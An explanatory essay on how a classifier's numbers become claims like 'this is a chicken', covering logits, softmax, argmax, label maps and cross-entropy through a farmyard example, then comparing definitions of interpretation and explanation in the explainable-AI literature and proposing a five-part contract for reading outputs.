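# How the numerical outputs of machine learning models are given meaning

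## How a classifier turns an input into numbers

A machine learning model is a program that computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure fits these numbers to examples. A classifier is a common kind of model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. *Image classification*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, mentions classifiers that detect damage after natural disasters, monitor crops and help screen medical images for signs of disease.

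A classifier returns numbers, but the people who use it describe its results in sentences such as "this is a chicken" or "this scan shows a tumour". Several steps lie between the numbers and the sentence. A made-up example illustrates them, in which a classifier with three classes (chicken, duck and goose) receives a photograph of a bird in a farmyard.

### From the photograph to three scores

A digital photograph is already a set of numbers before a model processes it. Each pixel has three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Software arranges them in a tensor, a block of numbers with fixed dimensions. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, passes a photograph to a classifier as a tensor of 224 by 224 by 3, or 150,528 numbers. The code first divides each number by 255 so that they all lie between 0 and 1. If a photograph shows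 a bird on straw, no entry in the tensor indicates which pixels belong to the bird. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the vocabulary of explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of models understandable to people, describes how the notion of a chicken is reduced to a set of points and then to tensors of bytes.

Even this first step involves choices. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation for another widely used library's ready-made models, warns that there is no standard way to prepare a picture, because the right way depends on how the model was trained. The wrong preparation can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. It may not produce an error message, because a network fitted to values between 0 and 1 will generally also accept values between 0 and 255 and still return three numbers.

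The network is a function in the mathematical sense. In *Latent Cognizance*, Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021) write such a function as f with a subscript w for its parameters. The network in their experiment takes a pair of numbers as input. Its first layer forms 16 weighted sums of the pair, adds a constant to each and replaces every negative result with zero. Its second layer forms three weighted sums of those 16 results, one per class, and adds a constant to each. The two layers have 99 parameters in total. ResNet-50, an image classifier in PyTorch's collection, has 25.6 million, but it also consists of multiplications, additions and simple operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

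Suppose the last layer returns (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) for the farmyard photograph. These three numbers are logits, the unnormalised scores that a classifier gives to the classes. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, defines logits as the "pre-normalized outputs" of the model. Logits can be negative or greater than one, and they need not add up to any particular total. The word comes from statistics, where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p).

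### Softmax

Most classifiers with exclusive classes convert the logits with a function called softmax, which returns positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k, p_k is its softmax value, and the sum in the denominator is over all classes. In the example, the exponentials of the three logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105. They add up to 11.212, and dividing each by that total gives (0.659, 0.242, 0.099).

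Many other functions would also return positive numbers that sum to one. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note that credits softmax to Bridle (1990), singles it out by the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means preferring the most evenly spread numbers that the other constraints allow. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that softmax gets its name from being a soft version of a function that puts a one at the position of the largest score and zeros everywhere else. That hard version would turn the example's logits into (1, 0, 0). Softmax comes close to it when the scores are far apart. For example, multiplying the three logits by ten raises the first softmax value above 0.9999.

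Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting the same number from every logit does not change the result. The code in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, to avoid numbers too large for a computer to store. This turns the logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) into (0, −1.0, −1.9), which yield the same vector. A logit of 2.0 therefore cannot be interpreted without the others. A difference of 1.0 between two logits always means that one softmax value is 2.718 times the other, as with 0.659 and 0.242.

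Softmax values are positive and sum to one, like probabilities over a list of exclusive outcomes, and much software labels them as probabilities for that reason. Whether that label is accurate is a separate question. The TensorFlow tutorial even describes its vector of logits, before any softmax, as "rating the probability of each class".

### From the vector to a word

The next operation is argmax, which returns the position of the largest entry in a vector. Programmers usually count positions from zero, so argmax of (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) is 0. Softmax preserves the order of the logits so, as *Tangma* (2025) notes, a program that only needs the top class can skip softmax and apply argmax to the logits directly.

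Argmax returns only the position of the largest value in the vector, counting from 0. It returns 0 for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), even though the three values are nearly equal. In the Hugging Face guide, a classifier trained on photographs of food gives its top class a softmax value of about 0.32 and the runner-up 0.015, but the code that applies argmax returns only the top class.

To turn a position into a word, the software needs a label map, a table that assigns a class name to each position in the output vector. In the example, 0 is chicken, 1 is duck and 2 is goose. Real label maps are longer and look rather arbitrary. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists the 1,000 classes in the most commonly used part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Cock is 7, hen is 8, drake is 97 and goose is 99, because the classes are sorted by catalogue codes such as n07565083. People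 who submit results to the benchmark's test server must use a different numbering, which starts at 1 and follows the order of lines in a separate file.

Label maps for the same pictures can also differ in length. *ImageNet Data Set*, from the documentation for the DeepOBS benchmark suite, describes a version with 1,001 classes, including an extra one called "background". The TensorFlow tutorial also uses a model with 1,001 outputs. The argmax of its outputs is 653, and the code downloads a text file of names to look up the one for 653. If the extra class comes first, every other name moves back one place, so looking up the position in a list of 1,000 names gives the name next to the right one.

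### Where the computation stops

"The model says it's a chicken" covers four things at once, and they have different origins.

| | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The output vector | (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) | The network, followed by softmax |
| The position of the largest entry | 0 | Argmax |
| The class name | "chicken" | The label map |
| The claim about the picture | The bird in this photograph is a chicken | A person who reads the name as a statement about the photograph |

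PyTorch's sample code keeps the first three on separate lines. One line runs the network and applies softmax, another takes the argmax, and another looks up the name in a list of categories stored with the parameters. A final line prints the name and a percentage, which for the farmyard photograph would be "chicken: 65.9%". The printed line contains only the name and the percentage, and the reader connects them to the photograph. The explainable-AI literature calls this assignment of meaning an interpretation.

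Someone can have a classifier's whole output vector without knowing which class each number refers to. In *Which labels correspond to pretrained model outputs?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user had a trained ResNet but could not find out which label belonged to which output. ONNX is a file format for moving trained models between programs, and its documentation page *Choose appropriate output of a classifier* exports one classifier of iris flowers in several ways. With the default setting, the output for one flower pairs each number with its class: 0.953 with class 10, 0.047 with class 12, and almost zero with class 14. Another setting gives the same three numbers without the classes. The page notes that "labels are lost in the process", and that this version runs much faster.

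According to ONNX's *ZipMap*, the reference page for the component that attaches the labels, the values come from the tensor and the names come from a list that the exporter supplies separately. The number of names must match the number of columns, but the component doesn't check that each name fits its column. If someone swapped "chicken" and "goose" in the farmyard classifier's label map, every parameter and logit would stay the same, but the software would print "goose: 65.9%" instead of "chicken: 65.9%".

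Where the model ends depends partly on how it is packaged. In MMPretrain, a library of image models, the wrapped network returns only logits, and a separate post-processing function applies softmax and sets the predicted label. An ONNX file can store the class names inside the model itself. In both arrangements, the arithmetic on the pixels produces a vector with one entry per class.

### Training on labelled examples

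The parameters get their values in training. The makers of a dataset collect inputs and label each one with a number that stands for its class. The part of ImageNet with 1,000 classes contains 1,281,167 training pictures labeled this way. In the Hugging Face guide, the first training example consists of a picture and the label 79, and a reader needs the label map to learn that 79 means prime rib. For training, software typically treats the label as a one-hot vector, which has a one at the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere, so the vector for a chicken is (1, 0, 0). The arithmetic doesn't use the word "chicken", so anyone who later wants to turn positions back into words needs the same table that the dataset's makers used.

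Training then needs a measure of how far the output lies from the label. The usual one is cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{k} y_k \log p_k = -\log p_c$$

Here y is the one-hot label, p is the softmax output and c is the correct class. The label is zero for every class except c, so only the term for c remains. The loss therefore depends only on the softmax value of the correct class, as *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) states formally. If the dataset labels the farmyard photograph "chicken", the loss is −log 0.659, or about 0.42. If it labels the photograph "goose", the loss for the same output is about 2.32. The loss would be zero if the softmax value of the correct class were one.

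*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* gives a reason for ignoring every entry except the correct class's, using the vectors (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). They represent different classes, so if one is the prediction and the other is the correct answer, the prediction is entirely wrong. Yet they agree in three of their five entries, so counting the matching zeros could make the prediction seem 60 percent correct. The other entries still matter indirectly because the values must sum to one, so the correct class's value can rise only if the others fall.

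The procedure next computes how the loss would change if each logit rose slightly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that this rate of change is the softmax output minus the label. For the photograph labelled "chicken", this gives (−0.341, 0.242, 0.099). The first number is negative because a higher chicken logit would lower the loss, and the other two are positive because a higher duck or goose logit would raise it. The software uses these three numbers to work backwards through the layers and change each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often many times. Nakjai and colleagues made 40 passes over about 1,500 data points, after which their networks classified between 93 and 95 percent of the test points correctly.

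### Other kinds of output

The outputs of other kinds of models also have to be given a meaning. A regression model returns a quantity instead of a score per class, and an output of 2.4 for a photograph of a hen could be her weight in kilograms or her age in years. Some classifiers allow several labels at once, since a photograph can show both a chicken and a goose. They often apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to each logit separately. The logits of the running example would then become 0.881, 0.731 and 0.525, which sum to more than two, and someone must decide how high a value has to be for its label to apply. A language model returns one logit for every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into a vector with tens of thousands of entries or more. The software picks a position in the vector and looks up the matching text in a table, and a reader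 takes the text as an answer.

### What the task asks for beyond the right class

Engineers distinguish between functional and non-functional requirements. A functional requirement specifies what a system should return for a given input. For a photograph of a chicken, the farmyard classifier should return a vector whose largest entry is at position 0. A non-functional requirement covers something beyond correct answers, such as fairness or reliance on relevant evidence. For the same classifier, it might be that the output depends on the bird and not on the straw around it. Palacio and colleagues give a similar example, in which the area of the picture containing the object should get a higher relevance score. They argue that the usual mathematical form of a task leaves out non-functional requirements, and that explainable AI is essentially a search for evidence about them among tensors, probabilities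 and parameters.

Two versions of the farmyard classifier could both return (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) for the photograph, one because of the beak and the other because most of the chickens in its training pictures stood on straw. Both would have the same cross-entropy loss, about 0.42, because the formula uses only the label and the output probabilities.

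## What interpretation means, and how it differs from explanation

Someone who compares the two versions of the farmyard classifier may ask what she can conclude about the bird from the vector (0.659, 0.242, 0.099), and why each model returned it. Researchers in explainable AI use the words "interpretation" and "explanation" for these two questions, but they use them loosely. Palacio and colleagues collected definitions from twelve works published between 1986 and 2020. One work defines interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and another defines explanation in almost the same words. Dictionaries don't clearly separate the two words either, since five of the six reference works the team consulted define interpretation as a kind of explaining.

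### Facts, descriptions and meanings

Palacio and colleagues call the thing that an explanation describes the explanandum. They require it to be a plain fact, and they find such facts in low-level primitives, the mathematical objects that a model is built from or returns. In a neural network, these facts include the value of each parameter, the equations that connect the layers, the loss on a particular input, and outputs such as the softmax value 0.659. Barring software bugs, nobody needs to argue about them.

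One definition of an explanation is "the process of describing one or more facts", and its product is the explanans. Under this definition, the description must also help a person understand something related to the facts, and a description that only another program uses counts as part of a verification system.

One of their examples uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how much the loss would change if each number in the photograph changed slightly. Laying these values over the photograph as colours produces a heatmap that shows where small changes affect the loss most. Here the gradient is the explanandum and the heatmap is the explanans.

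A person looking at the heatmap still has to know how to read it, starting with whether red means a high or a low value. Palacio and colleagues call the agreement on valid readings a contract. Its simplest part is the colour scale, and another part connects the colours to the task. Their example uses Shapley values, numbers that divide a model's output among the parts of its input. They read high values on a chicken's beak as a sign that the model has detected the beak correctly and relates it to the class "chicken". This step is interpretation, which they define as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)".

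They think the step needs an explicit definition because people take it for granted only in familiar cases, such as when they accept a set of numbers over classes as evidence that an object is in a picture. No such convention exists for non-functional requirements, such as that a model rely on the bird and not the straw. Anyone who offers a heatmap as evidence about the straw therefore has to state how to read it. According to their review of the field, most researchers develop explanation methods and neglect this step.

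The authors also ask three questions of any explanation method:

- *What* does the method take in, and what does it return? The gradient method takes a model, a photograph and its label, and returns one number for each number in the photograph.
- *How* does it get from one to the other? This concerns the steps of the method. How the model itself reaches its predictions is a separate question, which the method is supposed to help answer.
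- *Why* did something happen? The answer depends on the interpretation. If the contract supports a causal reading, such as "the score was high because of the beak", the explanation addresses the why. If it supports only a correlation, it doesn't.

They treat the third question as optional. Someone who finds that a model is unfair can stop using it without knowing the cause.

### A definition narrower than its example

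Under the short definition, an interpretation assigns meaning to an explanation, but one of the clearest examples that Palacio and colleagues give involves no explanation. It is the statement that the result of argmax over a network's logits "corresponds to the predicted class". They note that users can accept this interpretation or look for a better one, for instance by refining the prediction with a graph of how the classes relate to each other. But logits are low-level primitives, the sort of thing an explanation would describe, and argmax selects the largest logit without describing any of them.

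One way to keep the definition is to treat argmax as a very small explanation. "Position 0" does describe a fact about (2.0, 1.0, 0.1), and it is easier to take in than the whole vector. But then nearly any summary of a tensor would qualify, and every answer a classifier printed would count as an explanation of its own output, even though "position 0" contains no information about the beak or the straw.

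The definition is simpler without the words in brackets. The paper's phrase comes from Wikipedia, whose entry describes the assignment of meanings to "various concepts, symbols, or objects under consideration". That covers an output vector as well as a heatmap. On this wider definition, an interpretation assigns a meaning in terms of the task to a formal object, whether or not the object came from an explanation method.

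One notion can cover both cases, but the evidence for each is different. To check that position 0 means chicken, someone can run the classifier on photographs of birds whose species she knows. To check that red on the beak means reliance on the beak, she has to change the picture, for example by covering the beak and seeing whether the chicken score falls. A classifier that relies on straw rather than the beak could still pass the first check on every photograph taken in a farmyard.

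The paper is also inconsistent about direction. Its diagram shows interpretations running from the low level to the task, but its argmax example goes the other way, mapping the high-level action of predicting a class to an operation on a vector. Both directions occur in practice. A developer starts from the task and decides that argmax will count as predicting, while a user starts from the number and arrives at a statement about a bird. The developer's decision determines which class the model predicted, but not whether 0.659 is the chance that the prediction is right, which the user may also want to know.

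### Whether anyone can contest the assignment

Palacio and colleagues claim that people can dispute the meaning assigned to a description but not the process of assigning it. They reason that understanding always works the same way, in that people first describe facts and then assign meaning to the description.

This is hard to deny in a weak sense. Someone who says position 0 means "goose" rather than "chicken" is still assigning it a meaning, and nobody can use the vector as evidence about the bird without assigning a meaning.

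The stronger version of the claim fails because people can assign meanings badly. A developer might copy the label map from the wrong dataset, or choose how to read heatmaps after seeing which reading makes the model look sensible. A user might never have received the colour scale. The paper makes similar criticisms itself. It calls for the explainer and the listener to share a vocabulary, and warns that ambiguity can lead to misinterpretation. Its statement about how understanding always works is also a claim about human psychology, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it.

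They also claim that interpretations are valid as long as their statements cohere. This works for stipulations such as using red for high values, since no discovery about birds or networks could show that red is the wrong colour. "The argmax counts as the prediction" is also largely a stipulation, although it may prove a poor choice for some purposes. But "High values on the beak show that the model detected the beak" is a claim about the model, and it can be coherent and still be false. Coherence isn't enough for label maps either, since a map with "chicken" and "goose" swapped is consistent but wrong.

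### Whether an interpretation ends in a picture or a statement

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines interpretation as "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a predicted class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of", such as pictures or text. Abstract vector spaces are not such domains. A network represents a class by an output neuron, the unit that returns the class's score. People can't make sense of a neuron directly, so the method works back from the output to the input.

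To interpret "chicken", a search procedure looks for the picture x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

Here p(ω_c | x) is the network's output for class c when it receives x. The second term penalises pictures whose pixel values are far from zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a prototype of the class. With this penalty, prototypes tend to be mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour.

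The search can instead add log p(x), where p(x) estimates how likely a picture is to occur in the data. If both estimates are accurate, the sum equals log p(x | ω_c) plus a constant, by Bayes' rule, so the prototype is the most likely picture for that class. Montavon and colleagues compared three variants on a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but the prototypes looked realistic only when the search used a model of the data or a picture generator.

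This seems to be the reverse of what Palacio and colleagues describe, since their account goes from numbers to a statement about a picture and this one goes from an output to a picture. The difference is partly one of wording, because both accounts start with something people can't read and end with something they can. But they also disagree about when interpretation is finished. A prototype is another tensor of pixel values. Palacio and colleagues would call it an explanans, and someone still has to say what it shows. It may show what the network has learned about chickens, or only a pattern that happens to raise one score. The unrealistic digits that the network classified with full certainty suggest that the second possibility is serious.

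Montavon and colleagues also assume that each output neuron encodes the probability of a particular class. Their kind of interpretation therefore begins after someone has matched position 0 with chicken and taken its value as a probability.

Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision, shown for example as a heatmap. Palacio and colleagues would call the same heatmap an explanans, but only the name differs. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019), Roscher, Bohn and colleagues adopt both of Montavon's definitions but add that a collection of interpretations can explain something only in combination with knowledge of the subject and of the purpose of the analysis. For example, the question of why the classifier chose "chicken" for one photograph needs a different answer from why it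 treated two similar photographs differently.

### Whether interpretation comes before or after explanation

For Palacio and colleagues the explanation comes first and someone then interprets it. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, put the two in the opposite order. They start with evidence, which is objective information extracted from a model, such as gradients or parameters. An interpretation is a function g that gives the evidence a meaning, and the explanation is what this function returns:

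$$e = \xi(x, \hat{y}, M), \qquad E = g(e, x, \hat{y}, M)$$

M is the model, x is its input, and ŷ is its prediction. The method ξ extracts the evidence e, and the explanation E has to answer a user's "why" question. They write that evidence alone has "no inherent meaning".

The reversal is mostly a difference in wording. Both accounts include numbers from the model, a reading of them, and a statement a person can use. One uses "explanation" for producing the numbers, and the other uses it for the final statement.

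The more important difference is that Rizzo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about the model that must be testable. They call it faithful to the extent that it describes what the model does, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of the model. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful may mislead the user.

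Many networks compute attention weights to decide how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Researchers commonly took a larger weight to mean that a word mattered more to the output. Rizzo and colleagues write that later research disproved this reading. Palacio and colleagues more cautiously call the link contested, citing "Attention is not explanation" and "Attention is not not explanation". The dispute is about what the weights mean, not their values. A linear regression is easier to interpret. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so if the features are on the same scale, it follows from the formula that a larger weight means a larger contribution.

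This approach suits heatmaps better than argmax, because treating the class with the largest entry as the predicted class is a decision that no experiment on the network's inner workings could refute.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". They take their notion of explanation from the philosophy of science. Their main example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Someone could explain why it put an image in a category by deducing the classification from the image's input values, the network's structure and weights, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category.

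Erasmus and colleagues consider that deduction an explanation even though no doctor could follow it, because adding premises to a valid argument doesn't make it invalid. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, and interpretation addresses this by replacing the explanation with one that a person can follow, for instance one restricted to the pixels that most affected this one result.

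The terms explanandum and explanans refer to different things in these accounts. Palacio and colleagues treat the weights as an explanandum, something to describe. Erasmus and colleagues treat them as part of the explanans, because they help to account for the classification. This difference is only in vocabulary, but two other disagreements are substantive.

One disagreement is over whether an explanation has to help anybody understand. Palacio and colleagues say it does, so a printout of millions of weights would not qualify. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the printout can be part of a perfectly good explanation, and that complex networks are therefore already explainable.

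The two accounts also differ on the decision rule. Palacio and colleagues treat choosing the most probable class as an interpretation, while the other account treats it as a law-like premise inside an explanation. Their account makes it easier to see and question the fact that someone chose the rule, which is easy to forget when the rule is called law-like. The makers of the mammogram system, for example, could have flagged every image whose value for "dense" exceeded 0.3 without changing the model's weights.

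Erasmus and colleagues discuss one case that resembles reading an output. Suppose an explanation mentions a variable v and nobody knows what v stands for. Someone investigates the system and finds that it means tissue that appears white on an X-ray. Replacing v with those words throughout produces a new explanation, which Erasmus and colleagues count as interpretation. Replacing "position 0" with "chicken" is the same operation. On their account, however, interpretation needs an explanation to work on, and talk of "interpreting data" is derivative, whereas a farmer can read "chicken" off a screen without having any explanation.

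### Interpretability as meaning for a purpose

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary guidance on managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". This definition applies directly to an output, without an intervening explanation, and makes the output's meaning depend on the system's purpose. For example, the vector (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) means one more chicken in an app that counts a farmer's chickens, but in an app that refers every photograph with a top value below 0.9 to a person, it means that someone should look at the photograph.

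NIST's version of the three questions uses the same words as the scheme of Palacio and colleagues but divides them differently. In NIST's version, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what that means to the user. NIST thus groups the why with the meaning, and it suggests dealing with risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a prediction. But a user can know what an output means without knowing why the system produced it. A farmer may know exactly what "chicken" means in her counting app and have no idea whether the beak or the straw produced that label.

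In an earlier draft, NIST (2021) asked instead whether the output "can be used to make a meaningful decision", which is closer to a test of usefulness. The current wording may also change, since NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that it is being revised.

### Interpretable models

"Interpretable" also commonly describes a model simple enough for people to follow, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. Roscher and colleagues discuss related properties as transparency, and they consider even a neural network transparent in one respect, because people can write down its structure mathematically. Rizzo and colleagues object to calling any model intrinsically interpretable, because a model that is easy for a specialist may baffle everyone else.

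The output of a simple model also has to be given a meaning. If a short linear formula returned the logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) for the farmyard photograph, its user would need the same label map as the user of a large network. Inputs can pose the same problem. Montavon and colleagues list undocumented input features among the things people can't make sense of. If nobody recorded what the seventh feature measures, a reader who sees that its weight is 3.2 learns nothing about birds.

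### One vector under six definitions

The definitions differ on how to interpret the vector (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) and on whether the beak and straw versions of the classifier have different interpretations.

| Account | Interpretation in the farmyard example | Different for beak and straw? |
|---|---|---|
| Palacio and colleagues, with the wider definition | The largest entry is at position 0, so the predicted class is chicken | No for the vector, possibly for a heatmap |
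| Montavon and colleagues | A picture that strongly raises the first value | Possibly, if straw appears in the picture |
| Rizzo and colleagues | A testable reading of evidence about how the model produced the vector | Yes, if the reading is faithful |
| Erasmus and colleagues | A simpler version of the full deduction from pixels and weights to "chicken" | Yes, if the simpler version keeps the relevant difference |
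| NIST | What "chicken" means for the purpose of the app | No for the meaning, yes for the why |
| "Interpretable" as a simple model | None, because the term describes the model and not the vector | Only if one version is simpler to follow |

The last column separates two kinds of interpretation. Reading the vector as "chicken" makes a claim about the bird, which is equally right or wrong for both versions of the model. Reading a prototype, a gradient or a simplified deduction makes a claim about the model itself, so it can be right for one version and wrong for the other. Both kinds matter to someone using the model, such as a farmer who photographs a goose standing on straw.

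## The contract that gives the numbers a meaning

A farmer who reads "chicken: 65.9%" next to her photograph relies on an agreement she has probably never seen. Under this agreement, position 0 stands for chickens, 65.9% is a probability, and the app names the class with the largest value. Palacio and colleagues write down only one part of such a contract, the rule that argmax gives the predicted class. The rest should be written down too, because people can break most of it without producing a number that looks wrong.

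### Terms for variables and terms for values

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) formally defines interpretation. It describes models using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. In this framework, a model has an abstract structure, which consists of variables and processes that turn some variables into others. It also has an implementation, which gives each variable a set of values and each process a function.

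Neither part contains any meaning in human terms. Someone has to add an interpretation, which consists of three things:

$$\mathcal{I} = (\mathbb{H},\ \mathcal{I}^{A},\ \mathcal{I}^{C})$$

ℍ is a collection of terms that people understand. The abstract interpretation, I^A, assigns terms to variables and processes, such as "brightness" to a variable V. The concrete interpretation, I^C, assigns terms to values, such as "dark" to 0 and "bright" to 1. The two must agree, so the values of a variable named "brightness" cannot be read as sizes.

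Tull and colleagues illustrate the need for both with two variables, brightness and size, that can each take any real number as a value. The number 0.5 could be a value of either, so it has no meaning until someone says which variable it belongs to. The concrete interpretation therefore applies only to a value together with its variable. In the farmyard classifier, the number 0.242 is similarly ambiguous. It is the softmax value for "duck", but it is also the rate at which the loss would rise with the duck logit if the photograph's label were "chicken".

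Both maps are partial, so they may leave some things without a meaning. A longer example in the paper is a model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be, given the season. Its five variables are season, rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness. Rain can be any real number. A positive number r means r millimetres of rain, and zero and all negative numbers mean "no rain", so different numbers can share a meaning. For slipperiness, only the numbers from 0 to 1 have a meaning. The model's arithmetic allows a slipperiness of 1.7, but the interpretation gives it no meaning.

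Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their definition isn't fully formal, because they don't specify what makes a term "human-friendly". The definition therefore allows ImageNet's catalogue code n07565083 as a term, though the code would mean little to a farmer.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) builds on this work but uses a stricter definition. Under it, a model is compositionally interpretable only if it breaks down into parts that all have a meaning for people, combined by rules that people also understand. The models in that paper process short stories, and their parts correspond to words and grammar. The farmyard classifier would not meet this definition, because nobody has a term for the weighted sums in its middle layers, but it can still have an interpretation under the partial definition.

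### What a classifier's labels cover

In their treatment of classifiers, Tull and colleagues start from a distribution Data(x, l), which gives the share of examples that consist of input x with label l. A perfect classifier f satisfies

$$\mathrm{Data}(x, l) = f(l \mid x) \sum_{l'} \mathrm{Data}(x, l')$$

The sum is the share of examples with input x, whatever their label, so f(l | x) is the fraction of those examples that have label l. Suppose the data contain ten identical photographs, and people labelled seven of them "chicken", two "duck" and one "goose". For that photograph f returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If every input has only one label in the data, f assigns 1 to that label and 0 to the others. A trained classifier satisfies the equation only approximately.

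Each label typically stands for something specific. The inputs may consist of features that people understand, or they may be vectors without a meaning. Tull and colleagues interpret f as a whole as the process that maps each input to its correct label. They add that there may be no way to interpret how f does this unless someone breaks it into smaller parts.

This account leaves two gaps in explaining the farmer's screen. First, the term for f describes what the classifier is meant to do, so a classifier that confuses most geese with ducks would get the same term. Second, the account doesn't explicitly cover the vector (0.659, 0.242, 0.099). In the probabilistic setting used here, the states of the label variable include every distribution over the labels, but Tull and colleagues give a meaning only to the labels themselves, such as (1, 0, 0) for "chicken". Reading 0.659 as the probability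 that the bird is a chicken is the obvious extension, but it adds a commitment that a table of class names doesn't contain.

### Five clauses

A contract that covers what the farmer does with the output needs at least five parts:

$$K = (m,\ t,\ r,\ D,\ U)$$

Here m is the label map, t is the type of number, r is the decision rule, D defines each class, and U describes the population and the conditions of use. Suppose the classifier returns the vector v for a photograph x that falls within U. Under the contract, the user may then treat x as a picture of the class m(r(v)). If t is "probability", she may also say, for each position k, that x meets the definition of the class m(k) with probability v_k. The contract permits neither for a photograph outside U.

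| Clause | Farmyard example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label map | 0 is chicken, 1 is duck, 2 is goose | The user has a position but no class, or the wrong class |
| Type of number | Probability | Nobody can tell whether 0.659 is a chance, a score or a logarithm |
| Decision rule | Choose the largest entry | Two users can draw different conclusions from the same vector |
| Definition of each class | A chicken is a live domestic fowl of any age | Users disagree about whether a chick or a plastic hen counts |
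| Population and conditions | Photographs of a single bird in this farmyard, taken by daylight | The user reads a photograph of a tractor as a chicken |

The decision rule can also account for some mistakes being more serious than others, and the definitions specify what a class name refers to.

Three classes can be numbered in six ways, and all six work equally well for training. If the dataset's makers had numbered geese 0 and chickens 2, swapping the matching weights in the network's last layer would give exactly the same loss on every photograph. After training, though, only the numbering used in training fits the network's parameters.

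d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, make a similar point about networks that are supposed to contain logical knowledge. Without a principled way of connecting a network's states to logical statements, they argue, every network represents all possible knowledge, which makes the claim empty. One of their examples is a classifier with a softmax layer, which on their account encodes the rule that exactly one class applies. That rule stays true under all six numberings, so checking it can't reveal that someone has swapped "chicken" and "goose".

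Their example also depends on a decision rule. They count a class as true when its output equals 1, but no entry of (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) equals 1, so all three classes would be false. They avoid this by describing a softmax layer as one that selects the highest output, though in the farmyard classifier argmax performs that step.

Testing the classifier on photographs of known birds would quickly reveal a swap of names among three classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the overall accuracy might not reveal it, because swapping two names in a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time lowers its accuracy by only about 0.16 percentage points. Someone has to look at the results for each class to find the error.

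The last clause in the table doesn't fit easily into the map of Tull and colleagues. Their concrete interpretation attaches a meaning to a value of the label variable, whatever input produced it. Position 0 would therefore mean "chicken" even for a photograph of a tractor, for which softmax still returns three positive numbers that sum to one. Their equation for a perfect classifier doesn't constrain the output for a photograph x that never occurs in the data, because both sides are then zero whatever the value of f(l | x).

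Taken literally, this applies to almost every new photograph, since few are identical to a picture in the dataset. To interpret the output, someone has to specify a population that is wider than the dataset but still limited. In the doctoral thesis *Design by contract for deep learning APIs and models*, Ahmed (2024) notes that it is unclear whether users can trust a model's output, especially if the input comes from a region that the training data may not have covered.

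### Which statements about logits carry meaning

The type of number determines which statements about an output a user can make. Logits show this well. Softmax depends only on the differences between them, because adding any number c to every logit gives

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The factor e^c appears above and below the line and cancels, so a single logit means nothing by itself. Differences between logits do mean something. Dividing p_i by p_j removes the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

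$$z_i - z_j = \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

For chicken and duck, this is 2.0 − 1.0 = ln(0.659/0.242), apart from rounding. The difference of 1.0 is a log ratio of probabilities if the contract allows users to read the softmax values as probabilities.

If softmax is the only thing that gives the logits an interpretation, a statement about them is meaningful only if it stays true when we shift every logit by the same number. Subtracting 1.0 from each of the farmyard logits, for example, gives (1.0, 0.0, −0.9).

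| Statement about (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) | After subtracting 1.0 from every logit |
|---|---|
| The chicken logit is 2.0 | False, it is 1.0 |
| The chicken logit is twice the duck logit | False, the duck logit is now zero |
| The goose logit is positive | False, it is −0.9 |
| The chicken logit is 1.0 higher than the duck logit | Still true |
| Chicken has the largest logit | Still true |

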